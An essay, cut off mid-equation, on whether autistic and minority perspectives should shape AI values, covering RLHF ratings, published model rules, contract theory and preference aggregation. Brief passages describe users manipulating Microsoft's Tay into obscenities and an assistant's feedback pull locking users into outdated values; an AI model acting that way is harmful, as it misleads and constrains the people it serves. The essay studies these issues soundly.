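# Whether minority and neurodivergent perspectives should shape the values encoded in AI systems

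## How values get into AI systems, and whose views count as minority views

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. After this first stage, it continues a recipe, a sermon or a threat about equally well. Companies train it further to make it an assistant that answers questions, turns down some requests and keeps to a certain manner. Value specification is any process by which developers decide and encode how an AI system should behave. Besides safety rules, it covers matters such as how frank the assistant should be and how hard it should press someone who spends most evenings alone. No test can show which answers to these questions are right, so somebody has to choose. "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" in ethics, according to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an essay by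 ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, on how it writes its rules.

Choices made for a very large public tend to suit its typical members. This raises the question of whether people with uncommon moral views and neurodivergent people should also have a say in how AI systems behave. Neurodivergent people have minds that work differently from what their society treats as typical, as in autism, ADHD or dyslexia. A person can think both groups should have a say and still be unsure how much, or by what method.

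Autism is a lifelong condition that affects how a person communicates, handles social situations and experiences things like noise and light. An autistic office worker might tell an AI assistant that the team is going for drinks on Thursday and that bars are exhausting, then ask whether to go. The request isn't dangerous, and no fact settles it. The assistant could urge the worker to try an hour, say that skipping it is fine, or ask what the worker hopes to get out of the evening. Developers can steer that reply through ratings, written principles, and instructions or settings that apply after training.

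### Ratings

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as arguably the most common approach to aligning models with what people want. First, the model writes two or more answers to the same request, and an annotator, a person paid or recruited to label text or rate answers, picks the best one. The developer uses many such choices, called preference data, to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly people would rate an answer. This often involves the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns pairwise choices into scores. The original model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use the reward model in place of annotators because they could not pay people to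 read every practice answer.

Suppose ten annotators compare two replies to the office worker. One encourages going for an hour with an excuse ready for leaving, and the other advises staying home and suggesting a lunch instead. Eight annotators prefer the first, perhaps because they remember evenings they nearly skipped and were glad they hadn't. The reward model learns to score encouragement higher, and the assistant learns to encourage. Nobody at the company wrote a rule about after-work drinks. The assistant's advice came from eight people's sense of a good working life, and from the earlier choices of whoever recruited the annotators and wrote the guidelines on what "better" means.

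The two dissenters may have been careless, or they may have known from experience how a loud room affects someone the next day. A record of choices without reasons looks the same in both cases. A reward model takes the request as input along with the answer, so it can learn to score replies differently when a user mentions autism. But it learns this from what annotators think autistic people ought to do, and most annotators in an ordinary sample will not be autistic.

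### Written principles

In this field, a constitution is a written set of principles that a developer uses to train a model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a new one on 21 January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) credits five named people, several Claude models and many other contributors; Amanda Askell wrote most of the text. According to Anthropic, Claude uses the document to write practice conversations and rank possible responses, and the company can train later versions on the results. The ranking works much as it does in RLHF, except that a model applying the document does work that annotators would otherwise do.

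Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* supports more than one reply about the drinks. It asks Claude to respect a user's right to decide matters within their own life, and it counts paternalism and moralizing as disrespectful. It also asks Claude to attend to the user's long-term flourishing, and it lists "fostering isolation" as corrosive and "encouraging genuine connection" as a mark of real care. The reply therefore depends on what counts as isolation and connection, which varies from person to person. A Thursday night at home may be a warning sign for one person, while another needs it to get through Friday and finds connection in playing an online game for three hours with two old friends. The document points Claude to humanity's accumulated wisdom about how to be a positive presence in someone's life, but most writing on that subject presumably comes from people who are not autistic.

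Majority views can carry more weight through this route even though nobody votes. Because many people send Claude similar messages, Anthropic suggests that it imagine a thousand different users sending a given message and treat its answer as a policy for all of them. This exercise is mainly for decisions about risky requests, but if Claude applied it to the drinks example, most of the imagined users would not be autistic, so the reply that suits the group best may suit its autistic members badly. If a user mentions autism, the imagined group is narrower, and the reply then depends on what the model has learned about autistic people. Anthropic grants that its approach to ethics is not fully neutral, and says it aims for value judgments that "wide swaths of relevant stakeholders" can feel reasonably comfortable with. Anthropic could meet that standard even if a small group were thoroughly uncomfortable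 with those judgments.

OpenAI's counterpart to a constitution, the *Model Spec* (version of 27 October 2025), gives every instruction a level of authority. Root rules rank highest, and nobody outside OpenAI can override them. Below them, in order, come system rules, instructions from developers who build products on the model, instructions from users, and guidelines, which context alone can override. Two root rules are relevant to the office worker's question.

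One of them, "Respect real-world ties", was new that month. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI wrote it to discourage isolation and emotional reliance on the assistant. It does not require anyone to socialize, but its examples lean toward maintaining social contact. In one, a user feels like dropping all their friends because "they never understand me anyway". The approved reply says a short break can be fine, warns that not talking to anyone might leave the user lonelier in the long run, and suggests that the user tell the friends how they feel.

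Under the other root rule, "Uphold fairness", an assistant helping someone decide should consider relevant context, ignore irrelevant details, and avoid showing preference based on protected traits, unless law or context requires otherwise. The rule leaves open whether the worker's autism is relevant context, so that judgment has to come from training. If the assistant ignores the autism, the worker gets advice designed for somebody else, but if it relies on the autism, the worker may get advice based on a stereotype. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026) examines the risk of stereotyping by posing the same dilemmas with and without a disclosure of autism.

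Under another provision of the Model Spec, the assistant should describe the significant views on a contested topic fairly and give each attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. This is sensible for factual disputes, but in moral disputes it means that a view gets less room because few people hold it. A user can still ask the assistant to argue that view in full.

Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the document's wording, dozens of employees have contributed text, and a group drawn from across the company approves the result. Outsiders' feedback has led to many revisions, and both companies have run public consultations on their rules. Even after a sentence is added to the document, trained models do not always follow it. OpenAI says this is because training can lag behind the text, can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it, and can never cover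 every situation.

### Instructions and settings

The third route leaves the trained model unchanged and gives it instructions to follow when it answers. A company that builds a product on the model writes standing instructions, and users can add their own or choose from a menu. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT users can choose a base style and tone and adjust traits such as warmth and emoji use. Claude users can ask for blunt criticism. They can also stop Claude from suggesting professional help when they only want to vent, provided there are no signs of risk.

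For the office worker this is the quickest remedy. A standing instruction might say, "I am autistic. Do not encourage me to socialise for its own sake. Set out the costs and benefits and leave the decision to me." The advice then depends largely on the worker's own values, and no majority has to agree. But the developer chose which settings exist, which rules users cannot change, and what the system does when the user gives no instructions. People get the default if they have no diagnosis, would rather not disclose one to a software company, or never realised that the advice could be different.

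An employer can also influence how a model treats its workers. A personnel department might, for example, tell a workplace assistant to promote team events. Under the Model Spec, the department's instruction takes priority over the employee's. Anthropic likewise has Claude lean towards the business in a real conflict, but not to the point of actively harming users or deceiving them against their interests. Encouraging employees to come for drinks would be unlikely to do either.

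Assistants with memory adjust without being told, and this brings a problem of its own. Tomašev and colleagues model it with a simple rule. Let V stand for a user's values and M for the assistant's picture of them. At each step,

M(t+1) = (1 − λ) M(t) + λ V(t),

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the picture updates. If λ is 0.1 and the user's position on some question moves from 0 to 1 and stays there, the picture has reached only about 0.65 after ten updates. The model also includes a pull in the opposite direction, α(M − V), which draws the user back towards the assistant's outdated picture, and does so harder the larger α is. In the paper's analysis a strong, unchanging pull can lock people into values that no longer suit their circumstances. An office worker who refused every invitation in the first year and would now like some friends at work might go on receiving well-phrased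 reasons to stay home. These are results from equations and simulations, and the paper measured no real users. They do count against treating personalisation as a complete answer for people with unusual needs, since a setting that fits a person today can hold them in place later.

### Few, unusual, or powerless

"Minority" has at least three meanings in this debate. It can refer to a group that is few in number, a group whose moral views most people reject or have never considered, or a group with little power over the decisions that affect it. A group is often a minority in one sense but not another.

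A group can be a minority in number, in power or in its views. Left-handed people are few, but nobody expects them to have distinctive ethics. Women in countries that denied them the vote were a minority only in power, since they made up about half the population. The people who write a model's constitution are few but powerful, so they can put uncommon views into effect. For example, Anthropic notes that many people think it acceptable to claim to love a gift they dislike, but says Claude should not tell even white lies of this kind. OpenAI's default rules also exclude white lies. This shows that a small group with control over a model's rules can apply an uncommon standard to a model that a great many people use. It doesn't prove that the companies overrode the public, because someone who tells white lies to friends might still want a machine not to.

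The meaning of "minority" matters because each meaning calls for a different remedy. If autistic people are merely few, a developer can recruit more autistic annotators and combine the ratings as usual. If their moral views differ from the majority's, the extra recruits may still be outvoted, and the problem becomes how to combine the ratings. A group that lacks power can be surveyed at length while someone else decides how to use the results. Autistic people are certainly few, but the claim that their moral views differ needs evidence beyond the diagnosis.

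*An annotated introductory reading list for neurodiversity*, by Zaneva, Coll-Martín and colleagues, describes a problem familiar to disability activists. Some neurodivergent people are left out of discussions because they are assumed to be too disabled to speak for themselves, while others are discounted as not disabled enough to face real barriers. Some people have experienced both.

### The vocabulary of neurodiversity

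The activist Kassiane Asasumasu coined "neurodivergent" as a broad term that includes epilepsy, post-traumatic stress disorder, Parkinson's disease and cluster headaches as well as autism and ADHD. Other writers use it mainly for developmental conditions such as autism, dyslexia and dyspraxia (difficulty with coordinated movement). Zaneva and colleagues find no consensus on the definition. The group's size depends heavily on which definition is used, especially if depression and anxiety are counted, so anyone proposing to give neurodivergent people a share of influence has to specify one. Research relevant to AI and values has dealt mostly with autism, and its findings may not apply to people with dyslexia.

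Neurotypical people have minds that work in the ways a society treats as typical. Neuronormativity is the habit of judging everyone by the standard of neurotypical behaviour. An AI assistant displays it when it assumes that going for drinks is the healthy choice and asks only the person who stays home to explain why.

The British sociologist Damian Milton coined the term "double empathy problem" in 2012 to challenge the older idea that autistic people simply lack insight into others. On this view, autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, and the deficit is not on one side. For example, colleagues may read an autistic worker's silence in a bar as coldness, while the worker may read their casual invitation as an obligation. If this view is right, non-autistic annotators who rate advice for autistic users are prone to the same kind of misunderstanding. In OpenAI's example about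 friends who "never understand me", an autistic user might mean the phrase as a plain statement of fact, and advice to explain their feelings once more would miss the point.

None of this makes neurodivergent people a moral bloc. Zaneva and colleagues caution that neurodiversity is no monolith; they have in mind the differing standards of research fields and activist groups, but the caution applies at least as well to ethics. Autistic people include socialists and conservatives, believers and atheists, and some who would be first at the bar. (*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, a 2026 paper whose title uses the same word, concerns AI agents that behave differently from one another and not neurodivergent people.)

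### What "shaping values" can mean

People who say that minorities should shape the values of AI systems may be asking for any of four things. The most modest is that the system treat minorities well. For the office worker, this means getting a useful reply that neither scolds nor stereotypes. A developer could achieve this by guessing well, without consulting any autistic people, although the double empathy problem is a reason to doubt the guesses.

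Being heard when the rules are made is a matter of procedure. For example, autistic people could comment on a draft of the rule about real-world ties, and the people writing the rule could read those comments but change nothing.

Giving a group's views weight means letting them affect the result. For example, a developer who trains a system on annotators' ratings might count autistic annotators' choices more heavily on questions about autistic users. The weight can be large or small, and it doesn't guarantee a particular outcome, so a group may shift the average reply a little and still dislike it.

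A veto gives a group the most power, since no rule passes if the group rejects it. Autistic representatives could block any principle that treats a preference for solitude as a problem. They would need a way to decide who casts the veto when autistic people disagree, and other groups would ask for one too, including groups that object to treating someone else fairly. These are serious problems for vetoes, but they don't weaken the case for good treatment. Likewise, an argument that an assistant should give the office worker better advice does not by itself show that autistic people should control the rule behind that advice.

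## Arguments about fairness, knowledge and legitimacy

Philosophers who want people to have a say in the rules that affect them usually appeal to fair procedure, to the burdens a rule places on each individual, or to what people know about their own lives. These arguments justify giving people different amounts of power over the rules. Each can help the office worker get better advice, but none justifies giving autistic people a veto over the rule behind that advice.

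### A fair process

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, starts from the premise that reasonable people hold contrasting beliefs about how to live. As the American philosopher John Rawls observed, evidence and argument alone won't bring them to agree. This would remain true even if somebody discovered the correct moral theory, because they would have no reliable way of convincing everyone else. A company that built one moral doctrine into a powerful technology would therefore be imposing it on people who reject it, which Gabriel warns could lead to domination. Gabriel concludes that developers should choose principles through a process that people can accept as fair while they go on disagreeing, instead of trying to program in the true morality.

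A fair process for choosing principles for AI would give no party an arbitrary advantage and would include the reasoned opinions of "all who are willing to cooperate". Gabriel suggests looking for principles in ideas that people already share for different reasons, such as human rights, in what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society, or in the results of voting and public discussion. Existing codes of AI ethics are weak evidence of which principles people share. A survey of 84 of them found broad agreement on words like "fairness", but private companies had produced the largest share, and few came from Africa, Central Asia or South and Central America.

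A company might recruit annotators without considering disability and end up with no autistic people among them. That would give neurotypical people an arbitrary advantage, so the argument clearly supports giving autistic people a hearing. Whether it also supports giving their views extra weight depends on what "arbitrary" means. Suppose the company recruits carefully and counts every annotator equally, but the autistic annotators are still outvoted on every question about after-work drinks. One could say the majority's advantage isn't arbitrary because it won by being larger, or that it is arbitrary because people who bear none of the consequences are deciding for people who do. The argument supports extra weight only with the further premise that influence should grow with how much a decision affects someone.

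In a later essay, Gabriel turns from procedure to results. He argues that AI that helps run a society's basic institutions must meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights and produce fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst off. This demand for good treatment applies more clearly to a system that sorts disability claims than to a chatbot conversation about drinks.

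### Burdens on one person

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed a moral test in which the number of people affected hardly matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on his theory, contractualism, an act is wrong if it breaks any set of principles for general behaviour that "no one could reasonably reject" as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. The test compares the burdens that a principle and its alternatives would place on individuals, one person at a time. Someone has good grounds to reject a principle if they would bear a heavier burden under it than anyone would bear under an alternative.

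In Scanlon's example, equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station, and he is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Millions of viewers would each lose a little enjoyment, but no single viewer's complaint is nearly as serious as his. The station must therefore cut the broadcast, however large the audience.

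By the same argument, a developer can't justify a default by counting the users it suits if it burdens a minority more heavily than any alternative would burden anyone. Suppose an assistant encourages everyone to go for drinks, and the advice leaves an autistic office worker exhausted and ashamed. If the assistant first asked each user what they wanted from the evening, the others would lose a few seconds. The worker's burden is heavier, so it takes priority even if only one person bears it.

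The result changes if the alternative is an assistant that never encourages anyone. A lonely person who needed encouragement then also has a complaint, and it may be the stronger of the two. Contractualism protects people with heavy burdens, so it helps minorities only when they bear those burdens.

This argument supports treating people well but doesn't require consulting them, since a developer could apply the test alone. It also doesn't give anyone a veto, because only reasonable rejections count. Someone who hates a rule against discrimination can reject it, but disliking other people's equal treatment isn't a reasonable ground for doing so.

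Comparing people one at a time also causes problems. Parfit (2003), in *Justifiability to each person*, traces them to what he calls the Individualist Restriction, which says that a valid objection to a principle must rest on what the principle does to a single individual. If a lifeboat can reach either one swimmer or five, each swimmer has an equally strong complaint, so the restriction may require giving everyone an equal chance of rescue. On average, more people would then drown than if the boat went to the five. Parfit also finds that the restriction deals poorly with fairness when some people start out better off than others.

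The developer of a model with hundreds of millions of users would face the same difficulty, because it would have to accept a moderate harm to all of them to spare one person a slightly larger one. Some philosophers prefer a compromise in which the larger group prevails when the burdens are similar in size, but no number of trivial benefits can outweigh a serious harm. Under this compromise, a small group still has a strong claim against a rule that seriously harms it, but only a weak claim against one that annoys it.

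### The hardest case for the contract tradition

Scanlon's test and Gabriel's fair process both belong to the social contract tradition, which justifies rules by whether people would agree to them. This requires deciding who counts as a party to the agreement. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society from behind a veil of ignorance, which hides their own beliefs and social position. The veil seems ideal for protecting minorities, since anyone behind it might belong to one. Gabriel applies the idea to AI and thinks people would want safe systems and, he suggests more tentatively, human control. They might also oppose large gaps between those who gain and those who lose from AI. A strong version of this last principle would require AI to benefit the least well off most.

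Yet Rawls assumed that everyone in his idealised society would cooperate fully throughout adult life, and he left people with severe and permanent disabilities to later legislation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* (2013, revised 2026) explains. He also required the people behind the veil to have two "moral powers": the ability to form and revise an idea of a good life, and the ability to act on a sense of justice. They therefore know that they are not permanently disabled, so self-interest gives them no reason to fund access they will never need and some reason to oppose it.

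Many autistic people have both powers, so Rawls's exclusion does not threaten them directly. But some autistic people also have severe intellectual disabilities and could not fill in a survey or comment on a draft constitution. They are the most likely to lose protection if it depends on being able to join the agreement.

Eva Kittay, an American philosopher who writes about dependency and care, points out that everyone depends completely on others as a child, and many people do so again later. She argues that a theory about independent, productive adults overlooks both those who need care and those who give it, and that even a generous reading of Rawls cannot fix this. Martha Nussbaum, another American philosopher, argues that the social contract tradition excludes disabled people through its core ideas, such as mutual advantage between parties of roughly equal powers. She would start with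 what every person must be able to do and be to live a decent life, including having relationships and some control over their surroundings. She thinks society owes people these "capabilities" whether or not they can offer anything in return.

Defenders of Rawls have proposed several changes to his theory. Stark (2007) keeps its main elements but drops the assumption of full cooperation at the stage where the parties write a constitution. Henry Richardson would keep the veil of ignorance but remove the assumption that nobody has a severe disability. Nussbaum replies that a theory without reciprocity or roughly equal parties is hardly a contract theory any more.

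Silvers and Francis (2005), in *Justice through Trust*, keep the idea of a social contract but change the account of how people reach one. They trace the exclusion of disabled people, whom they call "outliers", to the assumption that making a contract means bargaining. Bargainers need similar strength and skill to take one another seriously, and some disabled people cannot bargain at all. But this view of contracts comes from nineteenth-century law, and Silvers and Francis propose instead that a social contract grows out of trust. People who cannot negotiate can still trust others and earn their trust, and doing so strengthens the general confidence on which cooperation depends. Silvers and Francis prefer this account to theories of care and capability, which in their view leave disabled people as passive recipients of help.

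Trust alone does not explain how someone who cannot state an idea of the good life could have one that counts. The two authors propose trusteeship, in which a person with a severe cognitive disability works out an individual idea of the good together with someone who knows them well. In later work they compare the trustee to a prosthetic limb, which performs a function for a person without replacing the person. A woman who has lived with her non-speaking brother for thirty years might tell a developer that a cheerful talking device distresses him. Her report is good evidence about him because he leaves the room whenever the device starts. If she adds that he would want the device to avoid discussing religion, she may be describing her own wishes.

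*Disability and Contractual Expectations*, a summary of Beaudry's book *The Disabled Contract*, argues that even these recent attempts do not entirely succeed, because they either fail to give people with severe intellectual disabilities a secure moral status or make that status depend on something else. The trust account seems to have this problem, since a person who can neither trust nor communicate would matter only through other people's relationships with them. It is safer to say that such a person deserves good treatment because things can go well or badly for them, and that trustees are a way to find out which. An assistant would then have a duty not to distress the brother whether or not he or his sister had agreed to it.

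The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises another difficulty, which affects articulate people too. A philosopher can stipulate that the people behind the veil of ignorance understand every kind of life, but stipulating this doesn't give the philosopher that understanding. Feminist critics made the same objection to men who claimed to imagine women's interests. A neurotypical developer who imagines being autistic faces this difficulty as well as the double empathy problem. In practice, then, working out what people would agree to still requires asking them.

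### What the people affected know

The argument from knowledge is that including minority and neurodivergent perspectives helps developers write better rules. A developer who wants to treat people well needs to know how a rule affects them. People harmed by a rule often notice the harm first, but others tend to discount their reports. Developers should therefore seek out those reports and be ready to change the rule in response.

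Feminist philosophers such as Nancy Hartsock and Sandra Harding developed standpoint theory, which holds that people in a subordinate position can come to see features of a social arrangement that those who benefit from it have little reason to notice. For example, someone who has never had to explain why they want to go home may not realise how often an AI assistant asks for an explanation. Standpoint theorists usually add that people don't gain this insight automatically, but by comparing their experiences and thinking critically about them. Recruiting one autistic annotator and recording a few responses would therefore capture little of it.

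In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the British philosopher Miranda Fricker describes two wrongs that can keep such knowledge from reaching others even when people try to share it. In testimonial injustice, prejudice leads listeners to believe a speaker less than they should. In hermeneutical injustice, people struggle to understand or explain an experience because their society lacks the concepts for it. For example, before the term "sexual harassment" existed, women who suffered it found it hard to say what was wrong.

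In annotation, a project manager may treat an autistic annotator's unusual ratings as carelessness. The rating form may also offer only "warm" and "cold", leaving no way to record that the annotator prefers a reply because it contains no hints to decode. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that undue distrust of disabled people's testimony helps negative, medical views of disability dominate.

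John Stuart Mill made a broader case for dissent in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that an unpopular opinion may be true, or may contain part of the truth that the popular one lacks. Even when it is false, answering it reminds people why they hold their own view. Discarding the answers of the two annotators out of ten who advised staying home also discards their reasons, which could have shown when encouragement does harm.

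Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, cites a 2024 study in which historically disadvantaged groups in the United States discussed rules for AI, and their rules differed from those of developers. The difference suggests that the developers would not have guessed the groups' views, but it doesn't show whose rules were better.

The argument from experience has limits. Experience gives people authority on how a noisy room affects them the next day, but not on tax policy, and an opinion isn't likely to be right just because it is rare. The argument supports listening to minority and neurodivergent people, and giving their views weight on subjects where they have relevant experience, because that experience is evidence. If careful interviews supplied the same information, a developer could do both without giving anyone a formal role.

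### Three choices that every process requires

Baum (2020) argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that a company can't avoid imposing its own views by building in society's values, because society has no single combined view to discover. Designers must decide whose views to include (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation). They can't leave these decisions to the process, because it can't start without them, just as women in the United States gained the vote only when men voted to give it to them.

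Deciding who has standing, meaning whose values count, raises the question of whether to exclude people such as violent psychopaths, who might teach a system to behave terribly. Baum sees a case for doing so, just as some democracies bar convicted criminals from voting, but warns that ideas of madness have changed greatly over time and that today's may be wrong too. This warning matters for neurodivergent people because a company that screened out annotators who seemed to lack empathy could easily exclude autistic people whose empathy the test failed to recognise. Children, too, usually have no vote, although about a quarter of humanity is under fifteen. Some people can take part only through a proxy, whom somebody has to choose.

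The method used to measure people's values can change the result, even when the people stay the same. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses. The annual rates ranged from minus 6%, at which the future matters more than the present, to infinity, at which the future doesn't matter at all, and much of the variation seemed to come from the method. He also imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. Her car would speed if it learned her values from her driving, but would save fuel if it learned them from a questionnaire.

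An office worker might say "I'd like more friends here" but decline every invitation. A company that studied only the worker's behaviour would conclude that the worker wants solitude, while one that studied only the statement might recommend going to the bar. People can also adapt to poor treatment until they say they are satisfied with it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses in connection with disability. An autistic person who has spent years learning to appear neurotypical might rate advice to keep doing so highly. Researchers often overlook these problems. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never defined values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

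Aggregating people's views by one person, one vote can let a majority override a minority's rights and interests. Grouping people can protect the smaller side, as when every American state gets two senators whatever its population. But a minority can also have too much influence. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it most, and a few persistent users taught it obscenities that many people did not want. Theorems also establish limits on how preferences can be combined.

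Baum concludes that consulting the public can at most reduce how far designers impose their own views. Baum's later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, considers people who interfere with the values before anyone combines them. Giving a group extra weight would create a reason to do this, for instance by recruiting only members who agree with the company. A process is still better if the company publishes whom it asked, what it asked them and how it combined the answers, because outsiders can then at least object to each choice.

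### Cruel and intolerant minorities

A critic may say that if uncommon moral outlooks deserve influence, so do vile ones, such as the belief that disabled children should not have been born. Neurodivergent people would be among the first to suffer if that belief shaped AI systems.

This objection is not decisive, because none of the arguments for inclusion depends on a view being rare. Gabriel's process is for people willing to cooperate with others. Scanlon's test ignores unreasonable complaints, and Mill asked people to hear and answer bad opinions, not to obey them. The objection does defeat a general veto for minorities, since intolerant groups would hold one too.

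In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue against training AI on people's combined preferences, mainly because cruel views can be popular. They cite estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 worldwide experience violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. In Iraq and Lebanon, fewer than half of survey respondents said that accepting a bribe at work is never justifiable. A system that faithfully represented people's values would have to represent these views too.

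Kazeev and Phan therefore want limits that no preference can override. The assistant should aim for competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, but it must stay accurate, honest and lawful. It may not tell a comforting lie even if the lie would help, and it declines when no answer stays within the limits. Within them, it can adapt its language and manners freely. It can also adapt to a user's values where people really disagree, if no external benchmark shows that one side is correct and neither side breaks the limits. Their examples include individualism versus collectivism, and direct versus indirect communication. By this standard, an autistic user's preference for blunt answers would be as legitimate as anyone else's preference for tact.

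The floor's four parts do not exclude everything its authors want to exclude. They clearly rule out helping with a bribe. But hitting children at home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions, and an assistant could accurately and honestly describe how to do it. Only the competence requirement could exclude such advice, and only if someone has already decided to judge it by what happens to the child. Kazeev and Phan also say that views about gender roles have no external benchmark, which by their own test would seem to make many such views legitimate. To exclude cruelty, the floor needs something like a list of basic rights, which Gabriel's appeal to human rights could supply.

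Competence raises a related problem for the office worker. Kazeev and Phan want advice judged by its results, and suggest "relational repair" as a measure for advice about personal relationships. A developer who applied that measure to everyone would assume that more contact means success. Kazeev and Phan answer that the measure should depend on the user's goal, and that an assistant should preferably ask when the context is missing, which would serve the worker well. They also want developers to publish each version of the floor and let affected communities challenge it, so people with uncommon minds would still need a way to speak up about its contents.

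### Majorities and moral truth

Majorities also have a serious claim. Gabriel's reasons for voting are that it may produce better decisions, treats people as equals, and lets more of them live under rules they have endorsed. Voting can also make those rules legitimate, which good arguments alone cannot do. If most of the public wants an assistant that encourages people to socialise, a company that gives a small group extra influence appears to treat everyone else as less than equal.

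In most cases, though, the public hasn't voted. Kazeev and Phan point out that aligning a model with combined preferences means aligning it with whichever preferences were sampled within the annotation budget. Democracies also limit what majorities may do, for example through constitutional rights, and governments that have ratified the United Nations disability convention must consult disabled people on decisions that concern them. A majority has a stronger claim to decide shared matters than to decide how another person should spend their free time.

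The objection still applies where one rule must cover everyone, such as a rule about which insults an assistant will refuse to write. A company that gives some people's views extra weight in setting such a rule owes the rest a public justification, and sympathy for the group is not a sufficient one.

Another critic says that consultation is irrelevant, because if deceiving people is wrong, it remains wrong whoever is consulted. Gabriel agrees that nobody can work out what ought to happen just by studying what people believe, since they could all be mistaken. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik's *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* likewise distinguishes combining moral considerations from combining people's views. A developer who reports that autistic people were consulted has not shown that the resulting rule is right.

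But consultation can provide evidence about what is right, even if it doesn't determine what is right. Whether an assistant should encourage the office worker depends partly on how the evening would affect the worker, who knows more about that than most moral theorists. Developers also have a reason to listen to dissenters because widely held views can be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how laws banned people with physical deformities from appearing in public and how states sterilised people they called "mental defectives" against their will. The officials responsible could have learned a good deal from the people they harmed.

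### Personal settings

If every user can choose how an assistant behaves, there may seem to be little need to argue about shared values. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and colleagues compared a fully inclusive society to a family that plays only card games a young child can understand, which soon bore the adults. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds that society is more like a collection of games, in which some suit everyone, others can be adapted, and nobody plays them all. Personal settings similarly let an assistant behave differently for different people.

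User settings help less when one person's choice affects others. Baum gives the example of a driverless car that learns from its passengers. They choose speed and everyone else gets the pollution, because only the passengers' preferences counted. An assistant can also affect people who aren't using it. A manager may ask for help writing an autistic employee's performance review, or a parent may ask how to stop a child flapping their hands, a movement that many autistic people find calming. The employee and the child aren't the users, so any settings they have chosen don't apply. Their treatment then depends on the model's default values, and on whether anyone like them influenced those values.

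### The idea of an autistic view

Inclusion can become stereotyping. A company that asks for "the autistic view" assumes that one exists, and may then apply it to every user who mentions a diagnosis. Zhang and Lu (2026), in *Beyond Preference Aggregation*, make this objection about categories such as "Global South users". Treating such a group as if its members shared fixed preferences hides the differences between them. A well-paid technology worker and an insecurely employed content moderator in the same country may have very different experiences of AI. Even well-meant efforts to collect diverse values can also turn people into data for others to use.

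Zhang and Lu would base people's authority on their exposure to harm from AI systems rather than on fixed identities. In the drinks example, a developer would look for people whom assistants had misread or pushed into unsuitable plans. Many would probably be autistic, but the group might also include people with ADHD, carers with no free evenings, and non-autistic people who dislike bars. The developer would learn what went wrong without having to decide what autistic people as a whole believe. This approach works whatever psychologists find about average differences in moral judgment.

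Exposure to harm can't altogether replace identity as a basis for choosing whose perspectives to include. Zhang and Lu offer no way to measure exposure, and they describe their framework as a critical lens more than a design. Some harms also depend on the identity label itself. If an assistant changes its advice when a user discloses autism, the people exposed to that change are those with a diagnosis to disclose, and a developer has to recruit them to study it. The developer can still record their disagreements instead of averaging their views into one position.

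Li warns that participation puts the work of explaining values on the affected groups, and that the results may depend on which groups have the organisations and resources to do it. The people a developer most needs to hear from may be the least likely to volunteer, such as an autistic person with a full-time job and little energy left for meetings.

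## What the mathematics of combining preferences does to small groups

A developer that recruits varied annotators still has to turn their conflicting choices into one way of behaving. The usual method counts every choice equally, but it can give a minority almost none of what it wants. Other methods come from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions. These methods protect small groups to different degrees, and most of them give the majority less of what it wants.

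Suppose an office worker asks an AI assistant whether a draft report is ready to send. In a hedged answer, the assistant praises the structure and wonders whether the middle could use another look. In a blunt answer, it says that the report is too long and that pages four to nine should go. Among the raters, 90% choose the hedged answer with probability 0.8, and the other 10% choose the blunt answer with probability 0.95. These figures are invented, and the 10% could be any group that likes plain speech. Whether autistic people tend to belong to it is an empirical question that this example doesn't settle.

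### One reward model for everyone

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends on the two answers' scores, r_A and r_B:

P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 3 and 2 predict the same choices as scores of 1 and 0. Rearranging the formula gives the gap between two scores as ln[P / (1 − P)]. A reward model trained only on the majority would score the hedged answer higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, while one trained only on the minority would score the blunt answer higher by ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94.

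A developer who pools the choices sees only the overall rate at which raters pick the hedged answer:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.725.

The pooled gap is therefore ln(0.725/0.275), about 0.97 in favour of the hedged answer. It differs from the majority's gap by 0.42 and from the minority's by 3.91, and it has the opposite sign to the minority's. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in general, a single reward model that best fits pooled choices predicts the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data.

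At this point the minority has lost the argument but hasn't vanished, since the scores still imply that 27.5% of choices go to the blunt answer. The next stage of training removes nearly all of that. The developer trains the assistant to earn high scores, minus a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. Let c be the weight of the penalty, π(y) the trained assistant's probability of giving answer y, and π_base(y) the starting model's probability. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of the field, give the ideal result of this training:

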